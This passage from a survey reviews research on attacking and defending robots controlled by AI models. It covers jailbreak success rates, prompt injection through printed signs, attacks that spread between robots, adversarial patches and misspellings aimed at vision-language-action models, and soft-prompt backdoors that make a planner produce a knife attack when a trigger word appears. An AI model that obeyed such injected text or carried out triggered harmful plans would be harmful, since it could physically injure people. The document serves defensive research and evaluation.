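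### Newer models and newer attacks

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai et al., 2026) tested how models that take images as well as text respond to harmful requests. The researchers paired each of 590 images of homes, workplaces, roads and other scenes with one harmful and one harmless instruction, and had the models answer "okay" or "deny". Without any attack, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model for robots, rejected 88% of the harmful instructions. GPT 5.4 Mini and GPT 5.4 Nano rejected 96%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 98%. These were easy cases, because the researchers had told the model that wrote most of the harmful instructions to make the malice unmistakable.

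The attacks were tested only on the Gemini robotics model, so the results don't show how well the GPT and Claude models would have resisted them. Describing the harmful act in harmless words succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases on four of the six image sets, and in 37% and 29% on the other two. RoboPAIR succeeded in 69% to 81% of cases on the same four sets. Giving the robot a villain's role, which had been the most effective BadRobot attack on GPT-4-turbo in 2024, succeeded in 1% to 47% of cases.

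The attack that exploits mismatches between what a model says and the commands it issues succeeded in at most 30% of cases. This is weak evidence that the mismatch has been fixed, because a model that can answer only "okay" or "deny" has no separate field for commands, so it cannot refuse in words while issuing the command anyway.

The near-perfect results for harmless wording may also overstate the danger. Rewording a request can remove part of the harm, and Yeke and colleagues counted every "okay" as a success without checking what a robot would have done next. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out the resulting plans in a household simulator. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, the same type of attack caused the intended harm in 32% of cases, compared with 48% to 55% for the other four attacks. Harmless wording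 seems to work better for getting a request accepted than for causing the intended harm.

In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. They gave it 20 requests made up of harmless-looking actions, with safe objects standing in for people and dangerous substances. Of these requests, 18 got past the safeguards and 12 achieved their harmful aim. The arm's own limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles were on throughout and did not prevent these tasks, although they might have made contact with a person less forceful.

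#### Spread between robots

Robots that work together may exchange messages in ordinary language, which can let an attacker who talks to one robot reach the others. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, using simulated groups of robots that patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital or escorted hazardous cargo. The attacker talked to one robot, which passed the harmful instructions on to the others. In the fastest case, every robot was under the attacker's influence after three rounds.

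The measure of obedience reached 1.00, the maximum, meaning that the first robot carried out every instruction it accepted, though it may not have accepted every instruction. Infectiousness, a weighted score for how far the behaviour spread, reached 0.90. The harmful acts included leaving a patrol zone and switching on a camera where people expected privacy. Most of the acts were inappropriate behaviour or malfunctions, but steering dangerous cargo into a crowd could injure many people at once.

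The attack relies on robots accepting instructions from one another, which they must do to divide up the work. A developer could let robots share observations freely but accept new goals only from an authorised person, though the group would then respond more slowly when plans change.

#### Which models the attacks have covered

Apart from the Gemini robotics model, most of the models attacked were no longer new in 2026. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the experiments on a single arm used GPT-4o. The study of robot groups covered Gemini-2.5-Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the last chosen because it represents the level of the Go2's voice system. Results on old models therefore still matter for robots that people own, but they are poor evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would behave.

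### Signs that a robot reads as orders

A printed sign can mislead a robot even after the attacker has left. In the CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI) experiments, prompt injections on printed signs redirected vehicles and drones, with success rates of up to about 92%.

Vehicles need to read text in images to obey stop signs and temporary signs for road closures and detours, which may not be on any map. Indoor robots need text too, for example to find a room number or notice that a floor is wet or a surface hot. Ignoring all text is therefore not a workable defence. Filtering out commands would not help either, because a genuine detour sign is a command, and a fake one can have exactly the same wording. The difference is whether the person who put up the sign had the authority to do so, which a camera image rarely shows.

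A developer could instead limit how text can affect a robot's behaviour. A sign might be able to make the robot slow down, stop or keep out of an area, but never cancel a safety rule or give it a new task. The robot could also check a sign's position, shape and colour against a map or traffic rules.

This restriction would still let a prankster strand the robot with a fake stop sign. That may be acceptable for a delivery robot in a corridor. But a car that stops unexpectedly on a fast road can cause a crash, and a car that refused all detours would be of little use. The right restriction therefore depends on where the robot works and whether it can stop safely there.

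### How a guardrail checks a plan

If a language model can't refuse reliably, a guardrail has to catch the harmful plan. RoboGuard, one such system, begins with general safety rules and a map of the objects in the room. A language model converts these into precise conditions in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. The rule that a robot must never touch a person while holding a knife could become

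G ¬(holding knife ∧ touching person)

where G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A program without a language model then goes through the plan. It accepts a plan that picks up the knife, puts it down and touches the person, but rejects one that skips the second step. Persuasive wording has no effect on this last stage.

RoboGuard uses a language model to write safety conditions and a separate program to check the robot's plan against them. In one of Taheri and colleagues' tests, a request included leaving an oven running with its door open. The language model wrote a condition that forbade switching the oven off, when the danger was that it stayed on. The checking program enforced this condition and let the plan through. Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in their tests resulted from an incorrect condition like this.

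Taheri and colleagues designed RuleGraph to avoid relying on a single stage. It splits a request into parts, discards the harmful ones, and writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule. It then merges the plans step by step, and a language model judge checks each result. The judge never receives the planner's explanation of why a plan is safe, so a convincing but wrong explanation cannot influence its verdict.

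The researchers compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard and with SafePlan, which screens a request and then checks the plan against conditions of its own. They used 70 purely harmful requests and 97 longer ones, most of which mixed legitimate chores with one harmful act. A mixed request counted as correctly handled only if the plan completed the chores and left out the harmful part. GPT-4o ran every component. Taheri and colleagues report these results:

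| Defence | Harmful requests that succeeded | The same, when the attacker could see the defence's decisions | Longer requests whose harmful part succeeded | Longer requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.5% |

Nearly all the attacks succeeded without a defence, so even the weakest of the three defences made a large difference. On mixed requests, RoboGuard and SafePlan usually failed by refusing everything or producing an incomplete plan. A household robot that refuses a whole list of chores because of one bad item is safe but annoying, and its owner may be tempted to turn the guardrail off.

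None of the 70 attacks on RuleGraph succeeded, which is encouraging, but the true success rate could still be about 4%. Taheri and colleagues wrote the longer requests themselves, with the other systems' weakness in mind, and they judged plans without running a robot. RuleGraph correctly handled all 40 harmless requests they tried.

It probably needs more computing than the other two. If eight safety rules apply to a request and no two plans are the same, merging them in pairs takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 planning stages. Each stage needs at least two calls to a language model, one to write a plan and one to judge it, for a total of at least 30 calls before the robot moves.

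### What guardrails catch and what they cost

The October 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested six guardrails under the same conditions, measuring detection, false alarms and delay. They gave a simulated household robot 300 unsafe instructions, each with five kinds of attack, and 300 safe ones. The unsafe instructions involved dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of the attacks caused the intended harm.

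Some guardrails check the request, others check the finished plan, and others check every action just before the robot performs it. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are models trained to recognise unsafe content. AgentSpec applies fixed rules, while RoboSafe has a language model reason about each action. Wang and colleagues report these results with GPT-4o as the planner, with "caught" meaning that the guardrail stepped in at some point:

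| Guardrail and what it checks | Attacks caught | Attacks that caused harm | Safe instructions blocked | Time added per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, request, text only | 60.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | under 1 s |
| Llama Guard, request, text and image | 45.5% | 28.6% | 1.7% | under 1 s |
| Llama Guard, plan, text only | 55.6% | 21.2% | 21.7% | under 1 s |
| Llama Guard, plan, text and image | 33.9% | 34.1% | 11.7% | under 1 s |
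| EMBGuard, plan, text only | 62.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | under 1 s |
| EMBGuard, plan, text and image | 33.8% | 31.2% | 19.4% | under 1 s |
| AgentSpec, each action | 19.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | almost none |
| RoboSafe, each action | 92.8% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 s |

The RoboSafe guardrail, which Wang and colleagues describe as the strongest defence, hardly distinguished attacks from safe instructions. It intervened in 92.8% of the attacks and 91.0% of the safe instructions. The robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe, compared with 65% without a guardrail.

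Checking every action makes false alarms more likely because each check can be wrong. A check that wrongly objected to 5% of actions would interrupt about 40% of ten-action tasks. AgentSpec avoided this problem with narrow rules and left the robot almost as useful as before, but it missed four out of five attacks.

Llama Guard did best when it read only the request. It caught 60% of the attacks, blocked fewer than 3% of the safe instructions, and came first in Wang and colleagues' overall ranking, but one attack in five still caused harm. In a home where one request in a thousand was malicious, it would also raise about 27 false alarms for each attack. Asking the user to confirm a flagged request might be reasonable, but it wouldn't help if the user were the attacker.

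Adding the camera image made both Llama Guard and EMBGuard catch fewer attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary kitchen scene makes a dangerous request seem more innocent. The image also reduced false alarms, so these guardrails may simply have become more lenient. None of the five attacks altered the image, so the benchmark provides no evidence about printed signs. It also did not cover planners with a backdoor, which can produce harmful plans from innocent requests.

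#### The importance of timing

Delay matters more for some robots than for others. RoboGuard added 7.6 seconds to a safe task on average, and MADRA, in which several language models debate whether a request is safe, added 9.7 seconds. Someone who has asked a robot to tidy the kitchen might not mind the wait, but someone offering a handshake would have lowered their hand long before the robot responded. The scene can also change during the check, so a plan that was safe when the guardrail received it may be unsafe by the time the robot starts to move.

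A guardrail that checks the request can stop an attack before planning begins. One that checks each action may stop the robot partway through the plan, when it is holding a knife or standing next to a lit stove. Stopping there is not necessarily safe, so the robot would also need a way to put things down and undo what it has started.

#### Why results for the same guardrail differ

RoboGuard let through 5.7% of the purely harmful requests in Taheri and colleagues' tests, but 23.9% of attacks in the household simulator still caused harm. The first figure is probably lower partly because they tested RoboGuard with the robot functions and type of map it was designed for. A buyer who installed it on a different robot might see results closer to 23.9%.

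The second figure is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that RoboGuard stepped in during only 18% of attacks, yet harm fell by 24 percentage points, more than so few interventions could have prevented. They credit RoboGuard's practice of sending rejected plans back for revision, so they may have counted some attacks it corrected as attacks it missed.

On the Gemini robotics model, RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 81% to 31% on one of the image sets, but made no difference to requests in harmless wording. Yeke and colleagues also tested safety instructions from Google, which the developer adds to the model's input. With these instructions, the villain role almost never worked on several image sets, but requests in harmless wording still succeeded at least 93% of the time on four of the six sets.

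Yeke and colleagues noticed that RoboGuard could lose words such as "boiling" or "violently" when it translated a request into the robot's functions. A function for handing over a cup may have no setting for the drink's temperature, and one for moving an arm may have none for force. The guardrail then approves the request as an ordinary handover because the word that made it dangerous is missing. Speed and force limits set outside the language model could make a violent movement less harmful, but they would not stop the robot from handing someone a boiling drink.

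## Tests on models that turn camera images into movement, and on hidden triggers

A language-model planner writes out its steps before the robot moves, so a guardrail can check them. A vision-language-action model instead turns camera images and an instruction directly into small movements. Anyone who can influence the images, the instruction or the training data may be able to change where the robot's arm goes.

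### From an image to a movement, hundreds of times

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts shared by modern models that turn camera images into movement. An image encoder converts each camera picture into numbers that describe its patches. A language model combines these with the instruction and, in some systems, with readings from the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into a movement, such as 4 mm forward, 2 mm down, gripper closed. Some decoders divide each direction of movement into a fixed set of steps and pick one, much as a language model picks its next word. Others calculate the distances directly, or start from random numbers and refine them.

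The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats with the same instruction. Many models output several movements at a time, and the robot carries out the first few before the model processes another picture. A simple task such as moving a bowl can take a few hundred steps.

Developers mostly train these models by imitation. They record demonstrations, often by steering the robot remotely, and adjust the model's settings θ to minimise

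−Σ<sub>t</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | images so far, instruction)

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated movement a<sub>t</sub>. The demonstrations mostly show tasks that go well, so the model has little practice with an arm that is already in the wrong place.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds or fails on a single picture, because the label is either right or wrong. In a robot's task, many slightly different movements would work equally well for a given frame, so there is no single correct answer to check against. Changing one frame also changes the next. If the arm moves a centimetre too far to the left, its wrist camera records a different view, and the model may respond by steering back or by producing a worse movement because the view is unfamiliar.

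Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, derive a bound on this effect. If d<sub>k</sub> is the distance between the robot's state and a reference path after *k* steps, and e<sub>k</sub> is the error in the movement at that step, then

d<sub>k+1</sub> ≤ α · d<sub>k</sub> + L · e<sub>k</sub>

Here *L* converts an error in movement into distance, and α determines whether an existing deviation shrinks or grows. Suppose *L* is 1 and every movement is wrong by 1 mm. After 50 steps, the bound is about 10 mm if α is 0.9, 50 mm if α is 1, and 209 mm if α is 1.05. When α is greater than 1, early errors matter most because every later step magnifies them. Puthumanaillam and colleagues use the bound to show how an attacker can keep a robot close to a path the attacker chose. The same calculation also describes drift away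 from the correct path.

### Measuring danger instead of failure

*ANNIE* criticized many studies for treating any malfunction as a safety problem. It used ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, to define three grades of safety violation.

A critical violation occurs when a robot holding a dangerous tool comes within a minimum distance T of a person, breaking the rule ‖x<sub>tool</sub> − x<sub>person</sub>‖ > T. A dangerous violation occurs when the arm or the object it carries exceeds a speed limit, or when the gripper opens at the wrong moment, for example while the robot is handing someone hot tea. A risky violation is contact with a forbidden object, such as a wall or a piece of equipment, on the assumption that nobody is within the robot's immediate reach. Only the critical grade closely resembles aggressive behaviour, though a robot can commit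 a critical violation without touching anyone.

The researchers built nine simulated scenarios, three for each grade, and collected about 2,400 sequences of images and movements. They attacked two models, Baku and ACT, in 20 test runs per scenario. Both models are small, with 10 to 100 million adjustable numbers compared with 7 billion in OpenVLA, a widely used open model. The *ANNIE* researchers report these results, where "task success lost" is the share of the model's ordinary success that disappeared under attack:

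| Grade | Task | Limit broken, Baku | Limit broken, ACT | Task success lost, Baku | Task success lost, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cut an apple with a knife | 70% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Critical | Open canned food | 80% | 30% | 100% | 55% |
| Critical | Open a box with scissors | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Dangerous | Place a cup on a plate | 10% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Dangerous | Put a fork near a plate | 100% | 50% | 100% | 65% |
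| Dangerous | Put an apple on a plate | 70% | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Risky | Put a sponge in the sink | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Risky | Pour wine into a cup | 30% | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Risky | Take coffee | 50% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers report average success rates of 52% for critical violations, 67% for dangerous ones and 50% for risky ones, but their results for the individual tasks average 72%, 52% and 50%. The reported averages make critical violations, the gravest grade, look harder to cause than dangerous ones, while the task results suggest the opposite. Without the scissors task, the critical average would fall from 72% to about 58%.

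#### From an altered picture to a knife near a person

In the apple scenario, a simulated arm holding a knife near a person is instructed to cut an apple. The attacker alters the camera images before they reach the model and leaves the instruction unchanged.

At each step, the attack calculates the movement a<sub>t</sub> that the model would produce from the unaltered pictures. A second network, the attack leader, takes the same pictures and the desired grade of violation. It outputs a small change Δa<sub>t</sub>, which specifies whether to increase or reduce the movement in each direction and by how much. Adding the two gives the target for this frame:

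ã<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>t</sub> + Δa<sub>t</sub>

The attack then adjusts each pixel by at most ε to bring the model's output close to ã<sub>t</sub>. After the arm moves, the cameras take new pictures and the attack leader calculates a new adjustment.

This can break the distance limit without any single movement looking alarming. For an invented example, suppose the person's hand is 50 cm to the side of the knife and the minimum distance is 30 cm. If each altered picture adds 5 mm of movement toward the hand, the knife uses up the 20 cm margin in 40 steps. The model may partly correct this because the apple now appears in a different part of the picture. If it corrected 2 mm of every 5 mm, the knife would need 67 steps.

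The direction toward the person changes as the arm moves, so an attack that pushes in a fixed direction soon stops pointing at the person. In one comparison, pushing the arm in random directions broke the limit in 10% of runs, compared with 30% for pushing it in a fixed direction toward the person and 50% for following the attack leader. The figure for random directions is the closest thing to a baseline, because the researchers do not report how often the robot broke the limits without an attack.

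An attacker may not have to alter every picture. In one scenario, an attack that altered about a third of the pictures, mostly in the early steps, succeeded every time, as did one that altered all of them. This fits the idea that early errors have the most time to grow.

The attack needs a lot of preparation, though. The researchers assumed full knowledge of the model and trained a separate attack leader for each scenario on about 240 sequences. Each leader struggled with tasks outside its training data. When the researchers attacked ACT through a substitute model, the success rate dropped from 50% to 10%. The attacker also needs access to the camera images, for example through a tampered camera or the connection to a remote server.

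#### What the physical runs left out

The physical test used one model, ACT, and one instruction, and the robot arm moved a knife toward a person in 4 of 10 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. The researchers counted a trial when the arm pointed the knife at the person and moved closer. They do not report how close the knife came, and they did not try to cause speed violations or forbidden contact on the physical robot.

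The arm only replayed movements, so the test left out the feedback that makes attacks on these models different from attacks on classifiers. A live model might have steered the knife back to the apple or even further away from it.

### A patch, a ball and a misspelt instruction

Three attacks from 2026 don't require access to the connection between the camera and the model. In the first, described in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) printed a patterned square 18 cm across and mounted it facing a robot's camera. They designed the pattern to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to make the arm follow a more sharply curved path.

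Earlier patch attacks assumed that the attacker could study a complete run in advance. Wang and colleagues used only the first 10 to 40 frames, and their patch still disrupted the rest of the task. Calculating the pattern took about 50 seconds on a powerful processor, and the attacker would then have to print it, so they would probably watch a robot do a job once and place the patch before it repeated the job. The attack also uses information from inside the model, so it would be easiest against a robot that runs a public one.

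Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a textured ball with a 3 cm radius in the workspace instead. They calculated the texture using only the models' outputs, which took about a week on one processor. The ball worked across 13 tasks and two models, Pi0 and RDT. Even when only one of the robot's three cameras recorded it, task success fell by 14 to 19 percentage points.

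Puthumanaillam and colleagues changed an average of 3.4 letters in the instruction. A person would still read the command as a request to put a bowl on the stove, but the robot put the bowl on a plate. The researchers traced this to the model's internal representation of the destination. When they restored the part for the misspelt word, the robot's first movements no longer headed for the plate, while restoring the parts for "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

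To find a misspelling that worked, their program ran candidates on the robot in the same scene and compared the resulting movements with those the model produced when openly told to do the attacker's task. It repeated the comparison on the new views that each candidate led to. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the model and a similar scene, and has to get the altered text into the robot's instructions. The four studies counted different things as success:

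| Attack | What the attacker changed | What counted as success | Result in simulation | Result on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ANNIE* | Pictures on their way to the model | A broken safety limit | 50% to 72%, depending on the grade | Knife approached a person in 4 of 10 replayed trials |
| Wang and colleagues | A printed patch in view | A failed task | 81% of OpenVLA's runs failed, with 30 frames observed | Task success fell from 72% to 12% and from 58% to 8% |
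| Yang and colleagues | A textured ball in view | A failed task | Task success fell by 31 to 40 percentage points | Task success fell from 43% to 18% (RDT) and from 60% to 28% (Pi0) |
| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | A few letters of the instruction | The attacker's chosen outcome in place of the requested one | 83% to 98%, depending on the model | Success at the original task collapsed |

The patch, the ball and the misspelling all worked on physical robots with the model running live, a test that *ANNIE* did not include. There is therefore much stronger evidence that attacks can disrupt a working robot than that they can make one dangerous.

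The percentages also have different baselines. Wang and colleagues counted every failed run as a success for the attacker, including runs that would have failed anyway. Without the patch, their physical robot failed 28% of its attempts at one task and 42% at the other, so the patch added 60 and 50 percentage points to those failure rates. Puthumanaillam and colleagues counted only scenes in which the model could do both the original task and the attacker's task when asked directly. Their figures therefore exclude failures the model would have made without an attack, but also exclude scenes in which the robot couldn't do the attacker's task.

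Yang and colleagues do not compare the textured ball with a plain one, which matters because these models are sensitive to clutter. Without any attack, changing the lighting and adding irrelevant objects cut Pi0's success rate from 75% to 35%, about as much as the ball did on a clean table. But a ball with a texture optimised only to make the arm shake reduced the success rate by just 8 to 12 percentage points, so most of the full effect probably comes from the texture rather than the ball's presence.

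#### Why a failed task is a poor measure of danger

The *ANNIE* results show that task failure can be a poor measure of danger. When Baku had to put an apple on a plate, the attack made it break the speed or gripper rule in 70% of runs but reduced its usual task success by only a fifth. Counting only failed tasks would have missed most of the danger. When ACT had to place a cup on a plate, the attack eliminated its task success but made it break the rule in only 20% of runs.

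In the group with the longest simulated tasks, the arm's direction of movement mostly shifted by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as the patch appeared. The ball made the arm deviate by an average of 19% to 27% of the distance between the start and end of the movement, or about 8 to 11 cm on a 40 cm reach. An arm that strayed this far could hit a person sitting right next to it. Neither team measured the distance to a person, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

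The misspelling gives the attacker more control, but it can redirect the robot only to tasks the robot would also do if asked directly. If the robot had learned to put objects into people's hands, an attacker might get it to hand someone a hot pan. A robot that had only learned to move bowls between a plate and a stove would give the attacker far fewer ways to cause harm.

### Behaviour planted during training

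The BadHMP backdoor targeted forecasts of human movement. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in planners that write a robot's steps in words.

They assumed that a large language model runs unaltered on a server, while each robot adds a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts the model to the robot's tasks. These numbers take the place of words at the start of each request. The attacker tampers only with the soft prompt, so an inspection of the large model would find nothing wrong.

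To plant the backdoor, the researchers added made-up trigger words to some of the requests in the training data and paired those requests with a harmful plan. If *F* is the planner, *x* an ordinary request, *y* its correct plan and y<sub>harm</sub> the harmful one, training minimises

average error(F(x), y) + average error(F(x + trigger), y<sub>harm</sub>)

The first part keeps the planner useful when no trigger is present, and the second makes it write the harmful plan when a trigger appears. In the main tests, the harmful plan had three steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand.

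The researchers tested seven language models with two triggers each. The attack success rates ranged from 97.3% to 100%, but they measure the share of the harmful steps that the written plans included. A plan to find and grab the knife without cutting anyone would have scored two thirds. At the lowest rate, 97.3%, the planner left out an average of 0.08 steps per plan, so at least 92% of the plans contained all three steps.

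Ordinary tests would have shown little sign of the backdoor. Without a trigger, the models scored 99.4% to 100% on a measure of how rarely harmful steps appeared in their plans. In a household simulator, five models with the backdoor completed, on average, 2 to 7 percentage points more of their ordinary tasks than clean versions did. Some individual task results rose and others fell, so this small advantage is probably due to chance.

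One model learned two harmful plans, each with its own trigger and a 99.1% success rate. The second plan was to put a cat on a stove and switch the stove on. An attacker could therefore prepare different plans for different homes.

A backdoor with poorly chosen trigger words might also go off by accident. When Al Nahian and colleagues used ten trigger words chosen without optimisation, other unfamiliar words in the same position produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With triggers optimised for the model, the figure was 2.5%. Unoptimised triggers make a backdoor easier for testers to discover, but also more dangerous for the owner, because an unfamiliar word such as a guest's name could set it off.

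#### The knife and the toy hand

Al Nahian and colleagues then connected a planner with a backdoor to a real robot arm on a wheeled base. The table held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. When they asked the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger word, it put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and made a cutting motion on the toy hand.

The demonstration shows that conventional control software will carry out such a plan, but the researchers do not report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded. The toy hand also lay still, whereas a person would probably pull their hand away. The attack's near-100% success rates come from seven language models that wrote plans, and the physical demonstration used one robot, although Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reported that success rate "across various robot models".

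The plan also depended on a cutting function that accepted a hand as its target. A manufacturer could restrict the function to food, but the robot would then have to distinguish hands from food reliably. A spoken trigger might also fail if speech recognition turned a made-up word into a familiar one.

#### How an attacker could supply the training data

To carry out the *MuTRAP* attack, a person must either provide the training examples for the robot's tasks or have access to the process that produces the soft prompt. A passer-by can't do either, but an employee of the manufacturer might be able to, as might a contractor who prepares training data or sells ready-made software for particular chores.

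Planting a hidden trigger can take few examples. Al Nahian and colleagues trained on 5,000 household plans and added each trigger to 10% of them, or about 500. In tests with ten and twenty triggers, even the least effective trigger succeeded at least 97.5% of the time when the share was only 1%. That is 50 examples, which one person could write in a day.

However, a manufacturer that receives the examples can inspect them. The planted plans contain the harmful steps in plain words, so searching the 5,000 plans for actions that involve a knife and a body part should find them, though a more careful attacker could use steps that look harmless on their own. A manufacturer that buys a finished soft prompt receives only lists of numbers, with no plans to search. A supplier of finished software therefore seems a more plausible attacker than someone who slips examples into a dataset.

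Li and colleagues warn that developers train models that output movements on demonstrations from diverse and possibly unvetted sources. Open X-Embodiment, a major collection, has about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. An average contributor would supply nearly 5% of it, so a malicious insider at one institution might be able to plant a substantial share. But recording thousands of robot movements takes much longer than writing 50 plans, and the recordings might show the robot doing something visibly wrong. The *MuTRAP* results do not show whether a similar share would work for such a model.

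### Defences and what they cost

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five ways of cleaning up an instruction before it reached π0.5, one of the more capable models in their comparison. They report both the remaining attack success and the share of ordinary performance that the model kept:

| Treatment of the instruction | Attack success | Ordinary task success kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 100% |
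| Standardising unusual characters | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| Standardising spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
| Removing punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| Correcting spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| Replacing the instruction with the nearest approved task | 7.4% | 94.2% |

The most effective treatment reduced success on ordinary tasks by about 6%. It also limits the robot to an approved list of tasks, which removes much of the reason for using a language model. This might suit a robot that sorts parcels better than one that helps around a home. Spelling correction leaves the robot more flexible, but an attacker who knew about it could look for alterations it would not correct.

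Wang and colleagues compressed or blurred each picture before it reached the model, but this helped much less. The failure rate with the patch averaged 81.0% without a defence, 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blurring. They do not report how much these treatments reduced success without a patch, but so little protection would hardly justify any reduction. The small effect of blurring is not surprising, because a printed pattern has to work despite changes in light and distance.

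The *ANNIE* results suggest that a limit on acceleration would catch some attacks. Baku often changed direction abruptly under attack, while ACT's movements stayed smooth. The researchers attribute the difference to how the two models scale their movements, though they did not test the scaling method in isolation. Baku uses the smallest and largest values in its training data, which can magnify a small error, while ACT uses the average and the spread. ACT still broke a limit in half of its runs, and a limit on acceleration would probably miss most of those violations because ACT moved smoothly.

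Al Nahian and colleagues suggest several defences against backdoors but did not test any. Some existing detectors look for an unusually strong link between one word and one output, and the researchers argue that spreading the backdoor over many triggers would weaken this signal. A guardrail that checks the finished plan could avoid this problem because it doesn't need to find the trigger. In the main tests, the plan explicitly included cutting a hand, which a rule about knives and people should block.

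A vision-language-action model produces no written plan for such a rule to check. A manufacturer could instead use a separate sensor to stop the arm when the tool gets too close to a person. This would work whether a patch, a misspelling or a backdoor had misdirected the arm, as long as the attacker could not also mislead the sensor. But it would also stop the robot whenever someone reached across the table while it was cutting, and these studies did not measure how many ordinary tasks would fail as a result.

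## Tests for harmful behaviour when nobody is attacking

A robot could also hurt someone without an attacker. Koren and colleagues think a visitor's accidental wiggle is extremely unlikely to trigger the punch, because movement data are so complex in space and time. They think it might still happen if such robots become common worldwide. Their experiment did not measure how likely this is, because every altered movement in it came from an optimisation program.

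### A tiny chance and many handshakes

If *p* is the chance of a punch in one encounter, and *n* encounters are independent of one another, the chance of at least one punch is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 10,000 robots each greet 100 people a day, they have 365 million encounters a year. If *p*, the chance of a punch in any one encounter, is one in a billion, the chance of at least one punch during the year is about 31%. The manufacturer would have reason to worry about that, even though the risk to any single visitor would be negligible.

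The result depends almost entirely on *p*, which is unknown. The same robots would punch about 365 people a year if *p* were one in a million, but about one person every 2,700 years if it were one in a trillion.

The complexity of the data is not enough to determine which figure is closer. A two-second recording contains 450 depth values (15 joints in 30 frames). Suppose the model were a simple weighted sum, and a visitor's wiggle shifted each value by ε in a random direction. The chance of matching the attack in all 450 values would be one in 2<sup>450</sup>, but a partial match would also have some effect. If half of the attack's effect were enough for a punch, three quarters of the shifts would have to go the right way, and the chance of that would be less than one in a trillion trillion. If a tenth were enough, only 55% of the shifts would have to go the right way, which would happen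 in about 2% of wiggles.

A person's joints also move together. When someone leans, their head, shoulders and arms all shift and stay there for many frames. If this left only ten independent choices, at least three quarters of them would go the right way about 5% of the time. Real networks are not simple sums, so none of these figures is an estimate of *p*, but they show that having many coordinates does not by itself make the accident rare.

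Encounters are not independent either, because someone with a tremor or a limp moves in a similar way every time. Suppose one visitor in a million moves in a way that triggers a punch once in a thousand handshakes, and nobody else ever triggers one. The average risk per handshake is still one in a billion, but a visitor who moves this way and shakes the robot's hand every day would have a 31% chance of being punched within a year. Testers could easily miss the problem if they recruited only colleagues without such conditions.

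Robots that run the same software can also fail together. A bad update might affect all 10,000 robots on the same day, so there could be no punches for years and then several within hours. The formula would then overstate the chance of at least one punch, and it would not show how many might happen at once.

Ordinary testing can't establish a very small *p*. After *n* trials without a punch, the true chance could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ten thousand harmless handshakes would be compatible with more than 100,000 punches a year in the example above. Showing that *p* is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a punch. A developer could run millions of slightly varied recordings through the model on a computer, but even 30 million harmless results would be compatible with up to about 36 punches a year.

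### Simulated workers who provoke accidents

A program can search for dangerous human movements rather than trying movements at random. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), Huck, Ledermann and Kröger let a program control a simulated worker next to an industrial robot and rewarded the program for getting the worker into danger. The worker only walks, turns and leans, as a careless person might, and does not tamper with the robot. The experiments tested a way of finding accidental triggers, but because these robots did not run on learned models, the results don't show how common such triggers are in a greeting robot.

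At each step, the program gives the simulated worker one of six walking movements, including standing still, and one of six upper-body postures. Each step lasts a fifth of a second and a sequence has eight steps, so there are 36<sup>8</sup>, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences of 1.6 seconds. The program leaves arm movements to the simulator, which, whenever the robot is close, tries different joint angles to see whether the worker's arm could touch it.

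A situation is unsafe if the worker and the robot are in contact and

F > F<sub>max</sub>

where F is the estimated collision force and F<sub>max</sub> is the limit that ISO/TS 15066 sets for that part of the body. Most sequences never reach an unsafe situation, so the program also needs to distinguish a near miss from a harmless walk. If the robot is within 1.5 metres and no barrier fully separates it from the worker, the danger score is

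(F / F<sub>max</sub>) · e<sup>−distance</sup>

up to a maximum of 1, where F is the force a collision would have had. At greater distances, the score is 0.01. A sequence that ends without an unsafe situation receives a penalty of 1 divided by this score. If a collision would have had 1.2 times the permitted force, ending half a metre from the robot costs about 1.4 points, while ending two metres away costs 100.

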